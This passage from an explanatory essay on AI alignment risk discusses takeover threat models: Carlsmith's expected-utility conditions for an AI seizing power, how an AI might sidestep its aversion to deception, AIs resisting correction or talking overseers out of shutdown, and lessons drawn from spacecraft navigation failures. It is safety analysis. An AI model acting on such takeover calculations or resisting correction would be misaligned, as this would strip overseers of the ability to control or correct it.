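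Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. But he sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be in too much of a hurry, or competing too fiercely, to accept the delay that sparing people would cause. They might also never get round to such a low priority. And a small motive would do little to stop an AI from killing people to win power. Overall, he guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people alive, on average.

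These are rough guesses. One commenter on Greenblatt's post accepted much of his reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could instil real concern for people could probably have prevented the takeover too. Greenblatt is also describing AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions. An AI with only slightly wrong values might care about people a great deal, which would protect them better but would also give it stronger opinions about how they should live. The argument that an AI would need few of its resources to keep people alive therefore offers some hope of survival and perhaps of good lives, but almost none of a near-best future, because people would still lose nearly all the resources that a better future could have used.

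### Cooperation might pay better than conflict

Whether an AI tries to seize power depends on its alternatives as well as its goals. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith divides the decision into five factors:

- Non-takeover satisfaction: how much the AI values its best peaceful option, *N*.
- Ambition: how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover, *S*.
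- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, *I*.
- Success probability: its estimate of the chance that its best plan would work, *p*.
- Failed-takeover aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing. We can write this as a low value, *F*, for the world after a failed attempt.

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs these roughly as someone would weigh a bet. It then tries to take over if

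*p*(*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

Suppose people reliably offer each of two AIs a billionth of all the resources it could ever control, assuming for now that neither has inhibitions about trying to take the rest. To each AI, complete control is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. The first gets 99% of its possible utility from the offer, so the rest of the universe would add only 1%. The second has linear utility, meaning that it values twice the resources twice as much, so the offer is worth only a billionth to it.

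| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Expected utility of trying | Easily satisfied AI (offer worth 0.99) | Linear AI (offer worth 0.000000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000001 | Cooperates | Tries to take over |
| 50% | 0.5 | Cooperates | Tries to take over |
| 99.5% | 0.995 | Tries to take over | Tries to take over |

If a takeover had a 50% chance of success, the linear AI would accept no less than half of everything in exchange for not attempting it. MacAskill gave a smaller-scale example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. If a successful takeover would win an AI a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, and the odds of success were 50%, people would have to offer it $500 trillion not to try.

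The last row of the table shows Carlsmith's main reservation. If an AI can take over very easily, even the final 1% is reason enough to take over. He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on this assumption. When takeover is harder or less pleasant, the AI's other wants can easily outweigh that reason. He imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. They stay home, because conquering the world would let them check the paperclip again and again but would take them away for a month.

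Inhibitions can also protect people when a takeover is certain to succeed. If the easily satisfied AI disliked deceiving people enough to reduce the value of winning by 0.02, a takeover would be worth at most 0.98 and it would never try. But an AI with many routes to power might find one that does not trigger this dislike. For example, if its concept of deception were slightly wrong, it might deceive people in a way that it does not classify as deception, and the inhibition would not protect them.

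Carlsmith thinks that if takeover were very easy, even an AI with excellent values would be tempted, unless it objected to takeover itself. Its rule might be lawful and kind, but people would still have lost control. Value fragility adds to the danger mainly when takeover is difficult. Because fragility applies to the AI's values as well as to people's, the AI might consider the future people would build so bad that even a risky takeover attempt seemed worthwhile.

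Developers could make the peaceful option better for an AI by giving it whatever it wants that they can easily provide. Suppose training has left it with an unintended desire for high scores. Its developers could promise it nearly the maximum score after each task as long as they do not catch it doing anything dangerous, plus a small bonus for good work. A satisfied AI might have less reason to cheat, just as a well-fed person has less reason to steal food. But it might also become lazy. If it also has a more ambitious goal, satisfying its desire for high scores could leave it free to concentrate on that goal. Developers would need to know most of what the AI wanted, and it might not tell them.

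Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be easily satisfied from the start. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) they recommend making each extra dollar worth less to an AI than the last, whatever else it wants. Their example is an AI for which wealth of *w* dollars has the utility

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

However rich this AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed, so trying is worth about 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay the *x* dollars they promise. Cooperation is then worth 0.51(1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about $394. That payment would give the AI 98% of the utility of owning the universe.

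Unlike most ways of shaping an AI's goals, the proposal tolerates large errors. Suppose training missed the intended level of risk aversion by a factor of 10,000, so that the 0.01 in the formula became 0.000001. The AI would treat a thousand-dollar bet almost as a linear AI would, but people could still buy its cooperation for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might be a good price for superintelligent work. An AI that was too risk-averse would cause a different problem, because it would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger sum it might not receive.

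Some evidence suggests that developers could train this trait, at least in a simple form. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four openly available language models to act like it. They tested the models on new kinds of decisions, such as ones that described a chance as "likely" instead of giving a number. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked examples or on pairs of better and worse answers. With the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every bet that the intended character would only just accept. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Turning down an imaginary gamble is very different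 from turning down a real chance to control the universe, so these results are better evidence about whether the trait can be trained than about whether it would hold when it mattered.

In Thornley and MacAskill's example, payment can deter the AI from rebelling only if it thinks people are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed. They accept that an extremely powerful AI may not meet this condition, and hope to hire somewhat weaker AIs to do the safety research that would make the powerful ones trustworthy. The proposal is therefore much better suited to the period before superintelligence than to a superintelligence that cannot lose. A commenter on a forum post of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that these weaker AIs might take the money, or do nothing, until later AIs were ready to take over.

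### Living alongside a much stronger species

In nature, creatures with conflicting interests often avoid all-out conflict. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and can catch rodents more easily around the monkeys. People and jellyfish sometimes harm one another but mostly keep apart, and people ignore almost all plankton. An AI with other goals might similarly trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to kill people, but also to cooperate with them or stay out of their way, so we can't tell from ability alone which it would choose.

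This is a fair objection to the view that conflict is automatic, but each kind of peace depends on a condition that a large gap in power could remove.

Trade lasts only while the weaker side has something the stronger side can't get more cheaply elsewhere. People protect bees partly because pollination would be expensive to replace. Horses lost that kind of protection when engines arrived. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that there are still plenty of horses, but only because some people like having them around. Unlike ants and people, an AI and people could talk to each other, which would make more trade possible. Eventually, though, the AI might be able to build a machine for any job a person could do, and run it for less than the person needs to live on.

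An agent has reason to avoid a fight that would do it serious harm. Rival gangs and companies usually don't try to destroy each other because even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage if it is desperate. A superintelligence with a secure lead would have less to fear from such damage, so it would have less reason to avoid a fight with people.

Indifference protects the weaker side only if the stronger one does not need the same space or materials. An AI that wanted to master the game of Go in a single data centre might never affect people, but one that wanted as much computing power as possible could take space and materials that people need. People have wiped out many rainforest species without hostility towards them. Counting peaceful relationships between species is also misleading, because the count mostly covers species that have survived.

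Natural coexistence is therefore a good reason for optimism about AIs roughly as powerful as humans, but a weak one for AIs far more powerful. How well people fare alongside a far more powerful AI depends almost entirely on whether it cares about them or wants little of what they need.

### It might discover what is good

Campos replied to von Wendt that an AI might figure out what is good and pursue it. If so, the gap between its goals and the right ones would shrink as it became more intelligent. For this to happen, moral realism has to be true, the AI has to be able to find the moral facts, and finding them has to change what it does.

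The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It conflicts only with the last of those requirements. Someone who accepts the thesis can believe in moral facts and expect a superintelligence to know them all, just as a historian may know exactly what a dead religion required without wanting to obey it.

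Philosophers were arguing about whether reason can determine what someone should want long before computers existed. David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Immanuel Kant held that morality binds every rational being, whatever it wants. Derek Parfit later challenged Hume's view with the example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, and most people find this irrational even though he has made no mistake about the facts.

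If Kant or Parfit is right, a perfectly rational agent would reject some goals. But a superintelligence need not be perfectly rational in this sense. Developers test whether a system predicts well and finds effective plans, and a system can do both while pursuing a goal that Parfit would call irrational. So even if someone proved that everyone has reason to be good, a particular machine might not respond to that reason.

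The orthogonality thesis also leaves open whether developers can choose an AI's goals. Carlsmith points out that a gun can fire at many targets, yet people can still aim it. Developers might be able to make an AI want to do whatever is right, even if it begins with some mistaken ideas about what that is. Such an AI would have a reason to correct its own moral errors, as people sometimes do. Campos's argument is therefore more plausible for an AI that is nearly aligned than for one that wants only paperclips, since the first may already care about what is right.

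Acting on the moral truth might still be bad for people. If Habryka's guess about impartial kindness were the moral truth, an AI that learned it might replace humanity with beings whose lives were better. That could be a near-best future, but people would not survive in it. An AI that found the moral truth would help people only if their lives or wishes had some special moral weight.

### The AI's own life might be valuable

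A universe without people could still have value if the AIs that replaced them were conscious and flourishing, though most discussions of misaligned AI assume it would have none. Total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible no matter who has it, have no basic reason to prefer a happy human to an equally happy machine.

Consciousness may also be fairly common among complex minds. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice from such a simple animal, it might also arise in machines. A civilisation devoted to paperclips might then consist of beings who enjoy making them, just as people enjoy owning expensive watches. An AI trained mostly on human writing would probably want things less alien than paperclips.

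Christiano is wary of comparing such AIs to our children because he thinks the comparison makes people picture them creating strange but wonderful art across the galaxies. The AIs might just as well resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space and maximises something like profit. Nobody knows whether such a system would feel anything. Even if it did, it might fill the universe with the most efficient machinery, whether or not that machinery enjoyed its existence.

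How much people would lose also depends on what they would otherwise have done. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would probably spend new wealth on themselves and their families rather than on creating as many happy beings as possible. If MacAskill is right that humanity would probably fall far short of the best feasible future, a civilisation of flourishing AIs might not do much worse by an impartial measure, and could conceivably do better.

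This argument meets only the most demanding of the three standards of harmlessness, and only if we judge the future impartially. It doesn't address whether people will survive or live well, and shows at most that a catastrophe for humanity might not be catastrophic for the universe as a whole.

### Almost right might be worse than completely wrong

In most of the cases so far, the worst a nearly aligned AI does is kill people or waste the universe. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that it could do something worse. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, but one that has almost learned human values might create enormous numbers of them and get something important wrong. Tomasik calls this a near miss.

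His simplest example is an AI with a perfect copy of humanity's utility function, *V*, except that an error has reversed its sign. The AI maximises −*V* and fills the galaxies with whatever people consider most terrible. Measured by the number of wrong symbols, this is about the smallest possible mistake, and it leads to the worst outcome. A more accurate copy of human values would make the outcome worse, because the AI would know more precisely what people most want to avoid.

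Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, and engineers could guard against it by having separate teams specify the goal and compare the results. But he gives a real case of a similar error in written instructions. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked its IT staff about a suspicious email. The staff member who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Complete gibberish would have done no harm, but after this reply the aide's colleagues gave hackers access to the campaign chairman's account.

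He considers another example slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong, and it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This would involve far less suffering than the reversed sign would, because the AI would not be trying to cause any, but it could still be much worse than a universe of paperclips.

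Near misses make it hard to judge whether partial progress on alignment helps. Tomasik describes the risk from near misses as a curve that starts near zero when nobody tries to give AIs human values, rises as they come close, and falls back to zero if they succeed completely. On the rising part of the curve, better alignment research would increase this danger, and nobody knows which part we are on.

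Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could have far more to lose than to gain from giving an AI an aversion to suffering. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. The aversion could prevent at most that millionth. But if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that it would end up reversed, so that the AI maximized suffering, then giving the AI this aversion would increase expected suffering. Someone who wants to create happiness may have little to lose and a great deal to gain, because the default future may contain little happiness.

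Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that had learned most human values might at least avoid the most extreme kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating them if that were useful. An AI with a distorted idea of consciousness might also create very few conscious beings. He thinks people who worry about near misses could do more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research in general.

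## What spacecraft navigation shows about small errors

Von Wendt compared releasing a superintelligence to launching an unsteerable rocket at Jupiter's moon Europa. We can check the comparison against a real flight, because NASA has a spacecraft on its way there now. Europa Clipper left Florida on 14 October 2024 and should begin orbiting Jupiter in April 2030, after a journey that NASA puts at about 2.9 billion kilometres.

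### How far an unsteered rocket would miss

Suppose a rocket flew for five and a half years without steering, and ignore gravity for the moment. The flight would last about 174 million seconds. If the rocket set off with a sideways speed that was wrong by 1 metre per second, which is slower than most people walk, it would miss by

1 m/s × 174,000,000 s = 174,000 km.

Europa is about 3,100 km across, according to Jspace News' *Europa Clipper's December 3 Earth flyby, explained* (2026), so the miss would be about 56 times the moon's width. A rocket aimed at Europa's centre can be off by at most 1,550 km and still hit the moon, so its sideways speed can be off by at most 0.9 centimetres per second. An error in forward speed also matters because it changes the arrival time, and Europa moves by its own width in under four minutes.

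Clipper's engines are not that precise. In *Europa Clipper*, a paper on the mission's first year, Cangahuala, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report that the first course correction was meant to change the spacecraft's velocity by 4.646 metres per second but changed it by 4.606. That shortfall of 4 centimetres per second was well within what the engineers expected, but it is more than four times the largest error an unsteered rocket could have and still hit its target. Von Wendt was right that such a rocket would almost certainly miss.

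### Why flying past a planet magnifies errors

A real route to Jupiter usually makes the problem worse, because it passes close to other planets to save propellant. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the Europa Clipper mission for NASA, explains in *NASA's Europa Clipper Zooming by Earth on Way to Jupiter's Icy Moon* that a probe can use a planet's motion around the Sun to change its speed and direction. Clipper passed Mars in March 2025, which slowed it from about 24.5 to 22.5 kilometres per second relative to the Sun and sent it back towards Earth. It then flew past Earth in December 2026 to pick up speed for the trip to Jupiter.

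During a flyby, the planet's gravity turns the probe's velocity relative to the planet, as Campagnola, Buffington and colleagues (2024) describe in *Europa Clipper Mission Analysis*. The closer the probe passes, the sharper the turn. A probe that arrives slightly to one side of its intended path therefore leaves in a slightly wrong direction, which can carry it further off course over the rest of the journey.

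The standard formula for the angle, θ, is

tan(θ/2) = μ / (*bv*²),

where *v* is the probe's speed as it approaches and μ is the strength of the planet's gravity, which for Earth is 398,600 km³/s². The distance *b* is how far from the planet's centre the probe would pass if the planet had no gravity. The distances that Jspace News took from JPL's trajectory data imply that Clipper's speed relative to Earth was about 11.6 kilometres per second, and that it would come within about 9,600 km of Earth's centre. These figures give a *b* of about 12,200 km and a turn of about 27 degrees.

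If Clipper had arrived 1 km further out, its turn would have been about two thousandths of a degree smaller, which would have changed its velocity after the flyby by about 0.44 metres per second. Over the 40 months from Earth to Jupiter, and still ignoring the Sun's gravity, that would add up to a miss of about 46,000 km, or 15 times the width of Europa.

The flyby also determines whether von Wendt's stray asteroid would matter. A rocky asteroid 10 km wide that passed 1,000 km from a probe at 10 km per second would change the probe's velocity by about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. On a straight flight of five and a half years, this would move the probe 2 or 3 km off course, and the probe would still hit Europa. But if Clipper had met the asteroid soon after leaving Mars and nobody had corrected its course, it would have reached Earth a little less than 1 km off course, and the flyby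 there would have increased the error to more than 30,000 km at Jupiter.

### How probes arrive anyway

Von Wendt's rocket is an open-loop system, meaning its engineers set everything at the start and make no corrections afterwards. Clipper is a closed-loop system. Its navigators measure its errors and correct them on the way, so they don't try to launch it with an accuracy of under a centimetre per second.

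The navigators track Clipper by radio in three ways. The Doppler shift, a change in the frequency of its signal, gives its speed towards or away from Earth. A signal's round-trip time gives the distance, and Cangahuala and colleagues report that these measurements scattered by less than half a metre when Clipper used its main antenna. Comparing the signal's arrival times at two widely separated ground stations gives Clipper's position in the sky.

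None of these measurements gives the whole path, so the navigators calculate where the probe should be from the forces acting on it, then adjust the calculation until it agrees with the measurements. They model very small forces. While Clipper was flying quietly, they could detect the push from heat leaving its solar panels when the panels' temperatures differed by only about 1 °C.

A correction based on a bad estimate could make the course worse, so before each one the team checks that its estimates of the path are stable and that any error in them is small compared with the planned change. It also checks that the spacecraft is healthy, that someone has tested the commands, and that the people involved have had enough rest.

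The team made four corrections between launch and the weeks after the Mars flyby.

| Date | Purpose | Planned change (m/s) | Actual change (m/s) | Difference (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2024 | First correction after launch | 4.646 | 4.606 | 4.0 |
| 30 January 2025 | Aim for Mars flyby | 4.562 | 4.535 | 2.7 |
| 14 February 2025 | Final adjustment before Mars | 0.0503 | 0.0508 | 0.05 |
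| 17 March 2025 | Clean-up after Mars | 4.174 | 4.154 | 2.0 |

The final adjustment before Mars was about a hundredth the size of the others, and its error was far smaller too. The navigators could make large, slightly inaccurate corrections early because they had time to measure the remaining error and fix it. After the last adjustment, they estimated that Clipper would pass within 3 km of its target point at Mars. They cancelled three more corrections planned for this period because the course was already good enough.

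Some of these changes were planned rather than made to correct errors. JPL's *NASA's Europa Clipper Uses Mars to Go the Distance* says that the navigators first aimed Clipper wide of Mars, so that it would not hit the planet if something went wrong soon after launch, and then moved it closer in steps. They knew the first course was wrong, but accepted it because it was safe while they checked that the spacecraft worked.

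JPL had expected Clipper to pass between 3,140 and 3,450 km above Earth's surface. NASA (2026) reported that it passed at 3,228 km on 3 December 2026, in good condition and on track for Jupiter. Its navigators still have many course corrections to make. NASA expected more than 200 before the mission ends in 2034, according to a release carried in Clarksville Online's *NASA's Europa Clipper Slingshots Past Mars for Critical Gravity Assist* (2025).

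Engineers allow for these corrections long before launch. An early NASA study, *Orbit Determination Covariance Analysis for the Europa Clipper Mission*, estimated how accurately navigators could follow a sample route among Jupiter's moons, partly to work out how much the spacecraft would need to change its velocity to stay on course. Syndercombe, Castellini and colleagues describe similar planning for JUICE, a European probe also bound for Jupiter's moons. Before its flyby of the Moon and Earth, navigators planned ordinary corrections, as well as emergency manoeuvres in case something went wrong or the probe had to avoid space debris.

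Voyager 2 shows how accurate this method can be over a longer flight. It reached Neptune in 1989 after 12 years, and its project manager told the Los Angeles Times, in *More Moons Found at Climax of 12-Year Journey* (1989), that it had arrived within 20 miles (32 km) of the target point. An unsteered rocket could match that only if its sideways speed at launch were off by less than a tenth of a millimetre per second, again ignoring gravity. NASA gives a more cautious figure of 100 km and compares this accuracy to sinking a golf putt from 3,630 km away, though Voyager's navigators, unlike a golfer, could correct its course along the way.

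### How steering failed on Mars Climate Orbiter

A space probe can be lost even when its navigators correct its course along the way. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, although its navigators had tracked it throughout the flight and corrected its course four times. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was a ground software file that contained numbers in the wrong units.

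The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft tended to twist it, and the wheels absorbed this twist by spinning faster. Small thrusters occasionally had to fire so the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong the push was.

The spacecraft engineers' software calculated the push from each firing in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software treated a push of 10 pound-force seconds as 10 newton-seconds instead of about 44.5. It underestimated the effect of every firing by the same factor of 4.45.

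One such mistake would hardly have mattered, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight twisted it more than it twisted an earlier, symmetrical spacecraft. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the orbiter daily. They later decided the flips were unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The small errors built up over the nine-month flight.

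Doppler tracking missed most of the error because it measures only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed the orbiter mostly at right angles to that direction. The push was also mainly at right angles to the orbiter's path, and it brought the orbiter closer to Mars than the navigators thought.

The navigators still had several warnings. Formatting mistakes had made the files unusable for the first four months, but within a week of first using them in April 1999, the navigators could see that the files underestimated the effect of the firings. During the spring and summer, different ways of calculating the orbiter's path gave different results, and the calculations that used only Doppler data consistently put it closer to Mars than the others did. The navigators discussed the problem informally and by email but did not report it through the project's formal system, and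 neither the spacecraft engineers nor the managers understood how serious it was.

The orbiter's onboard software calculated the velocity changes in the correct units, and the orbiter regularly sent these figures to Earth. The navigators did not learn about them until long after launch. NASA's board thought that comparing the figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

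On 15 September, the navigators made a fourth correction, after which they expected the orbiter's lowest altitude to be 226 km, just after it entered orbit. The correction went as planned, but they had calculated it from a wrong estimate of the orbiter's path. As the orbiter approached Mars, their estimate of its lowest altitude kept falling.

| Estimate | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| Planned at the fourth correction | 226 km |
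| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated afterwards with the right units | 57 km |

The orbiter could not survive below about 80 km. The late estimates were better because Mars's gravity had begun to pull strongly on the spacecraft, which showed up in the tracking data. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed a fifth correction that could have raised the orbit. But nobody had finished the tests and procedures for it, and the commands for entering orbit left no time to carry it out and check the result. Changing the orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's work for the lander.

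On 23 September, the orbiter fired its main engine and passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted. Nobody heard from it again. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went back into orbit around the Sun. Six days later, engineers found the mistake in the units.

In a statement that SpaceRef reprinted as *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed its checks for failing to catch the error more than it blamed the error itself. In JPL's copy of the statement, Edward Stone, then JPL's director, similarly regretted "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

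The same could happen to people trying to correct an AI. Developers often train AIs with a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. If the reward model overvalues confident answers, the AI will probably learn to sound too confident. Testing the AI with the same reward model would not reveal this, and further training with it could make the problem worse. The developers would need another source of information, such as experts who know the correct answers, and they would have to take any disagreement with the reward model seriously.

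### How much of this applies to an AI

The flight record supports von Wendt's claim as he stated it. On a long flight, a small error in an unsteered rocket's speed grows into an enormous miss, and a flyby can magnify the error thousands of times. Designing its successor or taking over a large part of the economy might be like a flyby for an AI, because mistakes that were tolerable before could then matter much more. If so, developers should, like navigators, check most carefully just before such moments.

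But unlike a coasting rocket, a superintelligence would notice if its plans went wrong and adjust them. It would be more like a probe that steers itself perfectly towards slightly wrong coordinates. If the coordinates are 100 km off, the probe will arrive 100 km from the right place, whether the flight takes five months or five years. Likewise, an AI that kept the same slightly wrong goal would have no reason to move further from the right one over time. It could still do a great deal of damage through stronger optimisation or imperfect successors, but we can't judge how likely either is from a rocket's miss.

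Navigators also have a precise target, since they can calculate years in advance where Europa will be and express any expected miss in kilometres. Nobody can specify a good future that precisely, so developers have no comparable way to measure how far an AI's goals are from the right ones. Mars Climate Orbiter is a better comparison here than Clipper, because its navigators had measurements that looked reasonable but left out most of the error. The lack of a precise target makes AI harder to steer than a spacecraft, and it supports von Wendt's pessimism more than his original comparison does.

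His choice of target makes small errors look worse than they may be. A rocket meant to land on Europa either lands or doesn't, and missing by 10 km is as bad as missing by a million. But a future can be partly good, and even space missions can partly succeed. Clipper should make about 50 close flybys of Europa, each over a different place, so one spoiled flyby would probably leave a gap in the map without ruining the mission. The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. Mars Climate Orbiter arrived about 170 km too low and was lost, but if it had arrived 170 km too high, its operators could probably have lowered its orbit later.

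The most important difference is that a probe has no goals of its own to protect. Clipper's navigators can plan on making 200 corrections because the spacecraft will carry out valid commands unless something breaks, and it won't send them false data to avoid a change of course. An AI that wanted to keep its goals might have a reason to ignore commands and send false data. Every successful flight to a distant planet has depended on remote steering, so past flights can show how valuable steering is, but not whether anyone could build a superintelligence that accepts it. Von Wendt doubted that anyone could.

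## Whether a mistake could be corrected after deployment

NASA lost the Viking 1 lander in November 1982 while trying to repair it. The lander had worked on Mars for six years and its battery was wearing out. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio, in case of problems they could not foresee in detail, so engineers sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a fix. Engineers guessed where the antenna might be pointing and tried to regain contact, but failed.

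In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky uses this story to argue that people could lose the ability to correct a superintelligence in much the same way. He compares the radio link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The link let engineers work around the lander's distance, but they still had no other way to reach it when the link failed. Unlike the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter, who steered with bad measurements, Viking's engineers destroyed their own means of controlling the craft. But the link had lasted for six years on Mars, so the story is better evidence that remote repair has a weak point than that it doesn't work.

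### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one real try at superintelligence. His argument has three premises, and a critic can reject any one without rejecting the others.

- A point of no return exists. Beyond some level of ability, a misaligned AI could defeat every attempt to stop or change it.
- AIs before that point differ from AIs after it in ways that matter, so a method that keeps weaker AIs safe may fail on stronger ones.
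- A misaligned AI past that point would resist repair.

If all three are true, nobody can test a safety method under the conditions that count and then try again if it fails.

In a passage quoted by a commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, from "After", when it could do both. They imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob might behave well because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so the test would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

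An AI's mind might also change as it became more intelligent, or it might build successors whose minds worked differently. Researchers could try to read its thoughts, or to convince it in a simulation that it had a real chance to take over. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that interpreting the results would require a theory of how AI minds work and change, and that nobody could fully test that theory until an AI actually had a chance to take over.

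Yudkowsky's engineering example is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993 after an 11-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown other probes, but its ground tests did not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

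The argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly, because gradual progress can still lead to a failure that can't be undone. In 1940 France could lose many skirmishes and keep fighting, but it could not lose the war and start again. The argument also doesn't assume that alignment must be perfect. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error and get an excellent future. They think nobody knows enough yet, and expect a "partially aligned" superintelligence to be catastrophic. This is a weaker claim than von Wendt's, because the danger they describe comes from poor understanding rather than from the mere presence of an error.

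Having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. That depends on how hard the task is. A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany had only one try at invading France through the Ardennes forest, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard, and compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had recipes that worked but did not know why.

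Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed at the odds in the same comments. If people had to get it right only once, and their only handicap was the usual optimism about their own projects, he would expect them to succeed about two times in three. But he expects that they would have to succeed several times, as AIs build further AIs. If two independent tries both had to succeed, the chance of failure would rise from one in three to 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. He also thinks that secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies make success less likely, and he puts the chance of failure under current plans at around 80% or 90%.

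### Why an AI might resist correction

A corrigible AI lets its overseers correct it, retrain it or switch it off, but most goals give an AI a reason not to allow this. Whatever its goal, an AI will usually achieve less of it if people switch the AI off or give it a different goal. The AI can recognise this just by predicting what will happen, without a survival instinct or any hostility towards people.

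An AI's reason to resist correction is stronger for some errors than for others. In the earlier example, AIs divide resources between happiness and variety, and people want an even split. One AI multiplies the two goods, as people do, but gives them slightly wrong weights. By its own measure, the split it prefers scores 0.5025 and an even split scores 0.5, so correction would lower its score by only half a percent. The other AI adds the two goods, so it scores 0.55 by spending everything on happiness. Correction would lower its score to 0.5, a drop of about 9%.

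In this example, the more harmful error also gives the AI a stronger reason to protect its goal. A slight dislike of deceiving people might be enough to make the first AI accept correction, but not the second.

Developers could try to make an AI corrigible whatever its other values. Steve Byrnes, in a comment on Grace's earlier post, argued that an AI that understood and respected people's desire for control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could still change course. Turner agreed that people could then use the AI's power to keep steering the future.

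This explains why von Wendt counts a steerable AI as fully aligned. He judges a rocket by where it ends up, so an error that people correct on the way does not count against it. A corrigible AI's goals could be slightly wrong for years without determining how the future turns out. Its overseers' goals would determine that instead, and the outcome would be good only if the overseers were reasonably wise and well-meaning.

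Corrigibility makes most errors less dangerous, but errors in corrigibility itself become more dangerous because they would prevent people from fixing the others. For example, an AI might accept every order to shut down but be willing to talk its overseers out of giving one. It might also let them change anything except what it counts as a correction. The update that moved Viking's antenna similarly prevented engineers from sending a fix.

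Microsoft wants to put human control above everything else its models do. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code takes priority over the policies of businesses that run the models, and those policies take priority over users' instructions. Neither businesses nor users can override the rules on human control.

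Microsoft's draft AI rulebook requires a model to fail a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. This targets the usual reason an AI would resist shutdown, which is that it can't finish its task once switched off. The draft also forbids models from expanding their own goals or hiding their reasoning from the people reviewing them.

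Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code, and plans to revise it before using it from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and does not offer it as a guarantee. Microsoft accepts that written objectives alone cannot ensure alignment and that models may behave differently in new situations. A model's first real opportunity to take over would be a very new situation, so the draft is better evidence of what Microsoft wants than of what its training can achieve.

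### What people could learn from weaker systems

Most of Yudkowsky's critics reject the second premise, at least in its strong form. They accept that weaker AIs differ from a superintelligence, but think people can learn enough from the weaker ones to make a large difference.

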